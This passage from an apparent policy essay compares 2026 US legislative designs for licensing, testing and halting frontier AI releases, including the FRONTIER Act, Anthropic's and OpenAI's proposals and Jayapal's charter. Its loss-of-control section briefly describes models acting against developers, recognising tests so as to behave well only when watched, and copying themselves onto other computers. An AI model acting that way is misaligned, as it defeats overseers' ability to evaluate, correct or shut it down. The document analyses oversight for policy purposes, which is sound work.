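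Private verifiers licensed by the Commerce Department would do most of the testing. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that only "very large" developers would need a verifier, meaning those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending on AI development over three years. Verifiers would have to judge whether, given the developer's precautions, a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. That requires estimating how likely a catastrophe is, which nobody can yet do reliably. The bill limits the damage from a wrong judgement, because an unfavourable assessment leads to publicity and a plan for corrections, and the emergency power is available only if the danger is imminent.

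Fathom (2026), a non-profit that developed and promotes this model of verification, praises the bill for not writing a single testing method into law. Fathom says verifiers would be accountable for real-world outcomes because the government could revoke their licences. But the bill protects licensed verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury, so a verifier that was merely careless would risk only its licence.

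### A duty of care, and approval before release

Senators discussed a broader duty in September. Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* describes a draft under which developers would have to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. Negotiators also wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, subject to challenge in federal court. According to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce would be able to demand proof that a company was taking reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test its products.

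A duty to take reasonable precautions can work without a fixed pass mark, as negligence law does. It could penalise a developer for omitting a safeguard that all its rivals use, but it is harder to apply to a precaution that nobody has tried. Reuters could not establish what would count as reasonable. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests and had not published any text.

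Pramila Jayapal, a Democratic representative from Washington state, has proposed a true licence for AI companies. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes her framework, which is modelled on the federal oversight of national banks. Congress would have to approve the charter of any AI company worth $1 billion or more, and a new federal authority would decide on charters for smaller companies. Companies would have to demonstrate the safety of high-risk systems in isolated government test facilities and get federal approval before releasing them. Inspectors could order a company to shut a system down.

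Of the six designs, Jayapal's relies most on immature tests, because a company would have to demonstrate safety before every high-risk release. Officials could approve almost nothing if they applied that requirement literally, and would otherwise need another basis for approval, such as a safety case, but the framework as reported does not provide one. Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, defends the plan by comparing AI companies with banks, pharmaceutical firms and nuclear plants, which already have to accept publicly set conditions before they can operate. Early nuclear regulators licensed reactors without being able to estimate the overall risk, but they relied on containment and distance from cities, for which AI has only partial substitutes.

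Many of the charter's conditions have nothing to do with testing. For example, companies could not own both AI systems and the infrastructure that runs them, and their boards would include a union representative. These rules could work whatever the state of the science, but a company could meet all of them and still release a dangerous model.

The table compares the six designs as their authors or news reports have described them.

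| Design | What can stop a release | Who decides | If the evaluation is late | Appeal | Weight on immature tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint | Nothing | The developer | The developer may release | None needed | Low |
| Anthropic's June framework | A missing or poor evaluation, or a finding of significant risk | An agency, or a court at its request | A missing or rushed evaluation is a ground for blocking | Fast court review | Low for three grounds, high for the fourth |
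| Anthropic's October draft | Foreseeable, imminent catastrophic risk | A federal judge | Not reported | Not reported | High |
| FRONTIER Act | Imminent catastrophic risk | The Secretary of Commerce | The release goes ahead unless an order forbids it | A hearing, then court review of a final order | Low at first, growing as officials publish methods |
| Senate draft | A model deemed unsafe | The government, with details undecided | Not reported | Federal court | Unclear |
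| Jayapal's charter | Failure to obtain approval | Federal officials | The model presumably waits | Not reported | Very high |

### When the evaluator runs out of time

Under OpenAI's blueprint, a developer may release its model without penalty if CAISI misses the legal deadline, even if CAISI lacked the staff or computers to meet it. Anthropic's June framework instead treats an evaluator's lack of time as a reason to block a release.

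The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, objects that OpenAI's gate would constrain developers only as far as CAISI has the capacity to evaluate their models. Suppose CAISI can complete one evaluation every 30 days, the deadline is also 30 days, and three developers submit models in the same week. Two of the models could be released without a completed evaluation. Developers tend to release models close together when competition is fierce, so the gate would be weakest when they had the most reason to hurry. A government could also reduce oversight by cutting CAISI's budget, without changing the law.

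OpenAI replies that the testing duty should begin only after CAISI has the people and equipment to meet it. A deadline also protects developers from an agency that delays every decision, and lets them keep improving models through frequent releases. This answer is reasonable for the first year or two but less convincing later, because the number of models and the length of each test may grow faster than CAISI's budget.

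If every model must wait for approval, a shortage of evaluators would block releases even though no legislator had voted for a ban. Until 1962, a company could sell a new drug if the FDA did not object in time. Congress then ended that automatic approval, and critics complained about delay instead. The United States has only about five frontier developers, though, so the number of evaluations is still small. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that government evaluations might be faster and more independent than a private industry of assessors built from nothing.

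OpenAI wants federal law to replace state rules on frontier safety. The state rules would lapse as soon as the federal statute took effect, but good evaluation methods could take years to develop. One concern is that California's requirements might end before the federal tests work. Anthropic would keep state laws unless Congress passes a federal regime at least as strong as the strictest measures in Anthropic's own framework.

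### Proving that a danger is imminent

If government can stop a release only when danger is imminent, it may act too late. Suppose Alder publishes its model's weights. The next day, nobody has started to make a weapon, so a judge could fairly decide that no catastrophe is imminent. Months later, the police might find someone with the model, a laboratory and a plan. The danger would then be easy to prove, but nobody could withdraw the weights.

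Fathom supports the FRONTIER Act but wants the government to have more ways to make companies fix gaps early "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". A forum post on the bill, *Congress moves at tech pace*, similarly complains that officials could act only on large events. They would learn about many warning signs, because developers would have to report stolen weights or a loss of control even if no one was hurt.

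According to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the FRONTIER Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Read literally, this requires the risk to be present or impending, but the catastrophe itself may be some way off. A model that could already help someone kill 50 people might therefore qualify on the day of its release. A court might instead apply the ordinary meaning of "imminent", but Congress could remove the doubt by stating which meaning it intends.

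The bill also lets officials issue a provisional order on a preliminary view, without waiting for an evaluation that proves the danger. Verifiers must report an imminent danger within 72 hours. Under Anthropic's reported draft, the government would have to go to a judge first, so how quickly it could act would depend on how much evidence the judge required. Anthropic's June framework had suggested temporary remedies for urgent cases, which would lapse if a court did not uphold them.

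Supporters of a narrow trigger can also cite Fable 5, which officials restricted over a jailbreak whose importance Anthropic and outside security experts disputed. A lower threshold would make similar decisions easier. But a power narrow enough to prevent that mistake could also prevent officials from acting on a real danger that tests had only partly revealed. The procedural grounds in Anthropic's June framework avoid some of this conflict, because officials could delay a badly tested model without claiming that a disaster was close.

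### After the November elections

None of the six designs had become law by early December 2026, and only the FRONTIER Act was a bill before Congress. The bill had 11 co-sponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that in September Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote in December.

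The elections changed the bill's prospects. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that the Democrats won both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They also cite a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the bill and might proceed without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The new version would override only state laws that are less strict, widen incident reporting, and add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build their successors. If the bill does not pass before the new Congress meets in January, it will have to be reintroduced.

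The Senate talks had stalled by 29 September, when *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that senators might fail to introduce a bill before the election. Two of the three main negotiators, John Thune and Ted Cruz, are Republicans who will lose control of the Senate's agenda in January. Anthropic's October text was a draft that the company was showing to lawmakers, and OpenAI's blueprint was never written as a bill. Jayapal's charter was still a framework on 28 November and did not yet define "AI company".

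Some Democrats want to go further than any of these proposals. Crowell & Moring describe a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would pause advanced AI development until Congress has created a federal safety agency. A proposal from Representative Ted Lieu would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. Under it, the government would not have to predict harm, but could act only after harm had occurred.

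President Trump could veto any of these proposals. In September he said that existing powers were adequate, which Reuters took as a sign that he would not sign a bill with new rules for AI. The Democrats will be well short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto, so a power to stop releases will need either his agreement or many Republican votes.

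## Matching legal force to the quality of the tests

Most of the federal designs would put every catastrophic danger under one kind of control, although evaluators can test a model's hacking ability much better than they can test whether it would escape human control. A legislator could instead take one danger at a time and ask four questions about it:

1. Can evaluators measure the harm, or something that reliably goes with it?
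2. Can a regulator see how the developer ran its tests, and repeat them?
3. If the harm occurs, can anyone stop it and make up for the damage?
4. Can officials change the rule quickly if it turns out to be wrong?

The answers about measurement and repair mostly decide which kind of rule to use.

| | People can stop and repair the harm | Nobody can stop or repair the harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Evaluators have a good measure** | Performance standard, with liability for damage | Licence that depends on a test result |
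| **Evaluators have no good measure** | Process duties, with liability for damage | Process duties, and a licence that depends on a safety case |

Licences are justified only if the harm could also be very large, because they delay harmless models too. Liability works only if the company can pay and victims can trace the damage to its model. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) favours insurance over newer market-based schemes, partly because insurance is a mature industry with experienced firms. But weak tests make it hard for insurers to price the risk.

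The other two answers affect how to write the rule. If a regulator cannot see the testing, a developer can appear to meet almost any standard, so the law should give evaluators access before it relies on the results. If amending the rule would take years, the legislature should put the aim in the statute and leave the exact number to an agency or a standards body.

### Hacking ability

Evaluators can partly measure a model's ability to attack computer systems by testing whether it can take over a test network, and officials can watch the attempt. As in any capability test, a failed attempt is weaker evidence about the model's ability than a successful one.

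A rule could take account of this difference. Suppose Alder, the imaginary developer, has a new model that takes over a simulated company network in 4 of 10 attempts. An agency rule might require that, after even one success, a developer limit the model's full hacking abilities to vetted security teams for 90 days. It might also set a performance standard requiring the public version to withstand a specified attempt to get round its safeguards. *From Principles to Rules* similarly suggests that standards bodies could set a level of resistance to jailbreaks for developers to reach. If the model had failed every attempt, Alder would not have these duties, but it could not claim that the government had found the model safe.

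The agency would have to replace the test often. UK AISI's expert-level challenges went from unsolved to mostly solved in about a year, so if Congress had written a limit into statute in early 2025, it could soon have had to amend it.

People can repair much of the damage from cyber attacks. A developer can withdraw a model from its website, and a company that was attacked can restore its files and sue. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that the incidents that leading AI companies had recently disclosed involved no widespread deaths and no damage above $1 billion. But a long power grid failure could kill people, and a developer can't take back weights it has published. The same hacking ability might therefore call for a performance standard if Alder offers the model through its website, but a licence if Alder wants to publish the weights.

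### Loss of control

Loss of control means a model acts against its developer's wishes and people cannot stop it. No test measures this danger well, since a model may behave well only because it has recognised the test. Officials can check whether a developer ran its tests, but they would need deep access to the company's internal systems to interpret the results. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, but a more capable model that copied itself onto other people's computers might be impossible to shut down.

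These answers support process duties and a safety case. Developers could be required to secure their weights, record what their agents do, report escapes and keep people ready to shut a system down. They would use the safety case to argue that these controls are enough, which is harder to show here than for misuse.

A release licence could also come too late, because the danger begins during training or internal use. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests that developers might have to submit a safety case before a large training run. That case would depend on forecasts of what the model will be able to do.

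Officials could instead limit something easier to observe. The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft in Congress, would let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models gain abilities, or what goes into building them. It could also require specified levels of human oversight. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

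Officials can measure computing power without knowing anything about a model's aims. A limit on the growth of a model's abilities is harder to enforce because it relies on capability tests, and METR could not get a figure it trusted for GPT-5.6 Sol. A duty of human oversight is fairly easy to inspect, but a person who has to approve hundreds of experiments a day may stop reading them.

A direct ban on self-improving AI would have to define the term. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026), who is generally cautious about new regulation, asks whether a ban would cover a coding agent that improves part of the training process, or an agent that runs experiments and picks the best results. He finds it more practical in principle to make developers evaluate an internal model before using it to build the next one, but asks who would set the criteria and decide that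 the model was safe enough for that work. A safety case requires the developer to argue first that the model is safe enough, but officials still have to judge the argument.

### Why one verdict on "maturity" misleads

Suppose a law imposed binding standards once a government body declared AI safety testing mature. If the body based its verdict on cyber tests, officials might start clearing models using loss-of-control tests that cannot support such decisions. A verdict based on loss-of-control tests could let developers avoid cyber standards that officials were already able to apply, and an average of the two would misjudge both kinds of test.

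If a law waited for good tests in each area separately, it would regulate the most easily measured dangers first, and the danger that is hardest to test may also have the highest stakes. Catastrophes from which society could not recover are hard to test for, partly because evaluators check tests against past harm and have no set of such catastrophes to use. A model capable enough to evade its developer is also more likely to recognise a test.

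None of this shows that loss of control is likely, but a poor test is not evidence that the danger is small. Legislators would do better to base the strictness of a rule on the possible harm and how likely it seems, and to use the quality of the tests to decide what kind of evidence the rule should require.

### Starting with principles

*From Principles to Rules*, by Jonas Schuett and colleagues, offers a way to begin regulating while practice is unsettled. It distinguishes rules, such as a speed limit, from principles, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed. Under its framework, how specific a requirement can be depends on how well people understand the risk, whether anyone knows what behaviour would reduce it, how much legal certainty matters and how far companies' interests match the public's. It bases the choice of who fills in the details on who has the expertise, can update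 the text quickly and is free of conflicting interests.

Schuett and colleagues applied these questions to nine safety practices from a British government list. They concluded that reporting duties could already be quite specific, because officials know roughly what information to request and companies have reasons to withhold it. They wanted requirements for model evaluation to stay general at every level, including in voluntary standards, because best practices did not yet exist in 2024 and a method that brings out one model's abilities may not work for another.

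They recommend starting with broad legal principles, such as a duty to reduce risk to an acceptable level. Regulators and outside parties would closely supervise how developers complied, and governments would urgently build up regulators' expertise. The requirements would probably become more specific as good practice emerged. The supervision would be demanding and could include a safety case before each new system, powers to investigate, outside audits and perhaps regulators based permanently in developers' offices. A government that adopted the principles without the supervision would have something close to self-regulation.

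The recommendation rests on seven assumptions:

- People understand the risks poorly, and the risks are changing quickly.
- Many safety practices are new.
- Developers are best placed to invent better practices.
- Developers' incentives differ from the public interest.
- Regulators have limited expertise and information.
- Regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules.
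- Frontier developers can cope with legal uncertainty.

Some of these assumptions have become less true of cyber security since 2024. UK AISI now designs and runs its own attack simulations, so an expert public body could help write fairly specific rules. The assumptions still describe loss of control well.

Part of the Great American AI Act, a June 2026 discussion draft from Obernolte, Trahan and four other House members (Roll Call, 2026), follows the same order. Large developers would publish and follow their own plans for catastrophic risk, and the Secretary of Commerce could later make rules setting minimum quality standards, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026).

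Critics of broad principles object that companies cannot tell what the law requires. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) finds this problem in the EU's AI Act, which requires evaluation without settling what it means technically, so companies have to define it themselves while experts still disagree about the methods. Schuett and colleagues answer that frontier developers are few and rich enough to handle the uncertainty. These developers can afford legal advice, but money does not protect them from arbitrary treatment, as Anthropic found when officials restricted Fable 5. A regulator could reduce the problem by publishing its decisions with reasons, so that each one guided the next developer.

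Regulators may also lack the expertise to judge developers' safety practices. Schuett and colleagues accept that regulators know less than developers, yet their approach depends on regulators' judgement. They argue that assessing a safety practice is much easier than designing one, and that regulators can ask outside experts for help. This is often true in other fields, but a building inspector usually has a building code to compare an architect's work with.

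The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, would instead rely on its licensed private verifiers. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, they would judge whether a very large developer's safety framework was adequate, and a separate auditor would check whether the company had followed it. This would bring in more specialists, but it would let private firms decide much of what "adequate" means.

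Nuclear power offers mixed support for starting with principles. *From Principles to Rules* says American reactor regulation moved the other way, from specific requirements towards broader principles. It adds that nuclear regulators initially knew more than the industry because the military had developed the technology, whereas AI regulators know less. But the case-by-case reactor reviews of the 1950s better fit the recommended order of principles first, then specific rules.

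### Who declares the tests good enough

A legislature could also set out the stages of regulation in advance. In Belfield's version, developers would first notify the government of large training runs, later submit risk assessments, and perhaps eventually need approval. At first, they would share their own test results. Independent bodies would then test the models too, and regulators might eventually be able to refuse a release.

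Belfield would tighten the rules as models become more capable and the risks rise, rather than as tests improve. More capable models may be harder to test, so a trigger based on test quality might never take effect. A trigger based on capability would give officials the power to act, but they might have to approve or refuse models before the tests were ready, and would then have to rely on safety cases.

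Someone must also decide when tests are good enough to trigger a legal requirement. Under the Great American AI Act draft, CAISI would decide what risk is acceptable, working with the White House science office, national security agencies and outside experts, according to the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*. CAISI could judge test quality in a similar way. But it depends on companies for access to their models, and they might cooperate less if a successful experiment would bring stricter rules. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) reports a related dispute in Britain, where some people want UK AISI to become the regulator and others fear that this would hamper its scientific work with companies.

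Developers who benefit from lighter rules may have little reason to improve the tests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that strict rules would cost a developer $200 million a year and would begin once a reliable test existed. The developer could bring the test forward by a year by lending evaluators $20 million worth of staff and computing power, but it would then face the strict rules a year sooner, for a total cost of $220 million.

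Developers do have other reasons to help, since they want to avoid accidents and lawsuits. OpenAI and Anthropic, for instance, have promised money to Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab. But these reasons are weaker when most of the harm would fall on other people, and a company that pays for a better test also helps its rivals.

### What the remedies would cost

A strict default could reverse Alder's incentive. Suppose the law lets Alder offer its model only to vetted customers if no adequate test exists by a deadline. That restriction would cost Alder $500 million a year. Once a test exists, a model that passes can go on general sale under the strict rules, which cost $200 million a year. Spending $20 million to bring the test forward by a year would then save Alder $300 million. This works only if Alder expects its model to pass, because a model that fails stays restricted.

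The default would also hurt customers who lost access to safe models and developers who wanted to publish their weights. If nobody managed to build the test, this harm would become permanent. That could easily happen with tests for loss of control, so legislators should choose a default for that risk that they would accept for many years. Restricted access would be easier to sustain than a ban, which a later legislature might postpone, as the EU did with its high-risk duties.

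Fixed dates are easy to write into law, and developers cannot delay them by withholding help from evaluators, but they may come too early or too late. They work best for tasks that companies know how to do, such as hiring outside safety auditors. The White House's Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to do this, according to Hashim and colleagues. Setting a date cannot ensure that scientists will have found a valid test by then. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem, though they note that the Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers to halt models almost immediately.

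An independent panel could give a separate verdict on each danger. Paying its members would cost little, but finding experts who had no ties to developers and would stay independent would be harder. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's report on California's law, lists 13 authors and 5 advisers. By the time it appeared, one author had moved to Anthropic and one adviser to OpenAI. Barring panel members from industry jobs for several years would protect the panel's independence, but fewer people would agree to serve.

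Public funding would reduce evaluators' dependence on developers. The Great American AI Act draft would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI in fiscal years 2027 to 2029, plus fees from licensing verifiers, and would let it pay technical experts more, Roll Call reports. That $300 million is 3% of the $10 billion that a single developer must spend on AI over three years to count as "very large" under the FRONTIER Act. The money could still pay for many tests that no company has a reason to fund. Congress could also fund measurement before deciding on any limit. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would have CAISI track how far AI systems can develop their own successors, according to the Office of Rep. George Whitesides, and OpenAI's blueprint would give CAISI a similar task.

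Sunset clauses limit the harm a bad rule can do, but they can also end a useful programme. The draft bill that would fund CAISI would also end its authority three years after enactment. By then the agency might have only just recruited its staff and checked its first tests, and a developer that disliked the tests could wait for that authority to expire. Congress could avoid much of this problem by putting the expiry date on particular test requirements instead of on the agency.

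Compulsory access would use developers' computing resources and staff time, and would give more people the chance to leak secrets. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used or released them. The government would have to pay these evaluators and move them regularly so that they did not start to identify with the company. But to assess the risk of losing control of an AI system, evaluators need to see how a developer trains and monitors its models, and public funding alone would not entitle them to that information.
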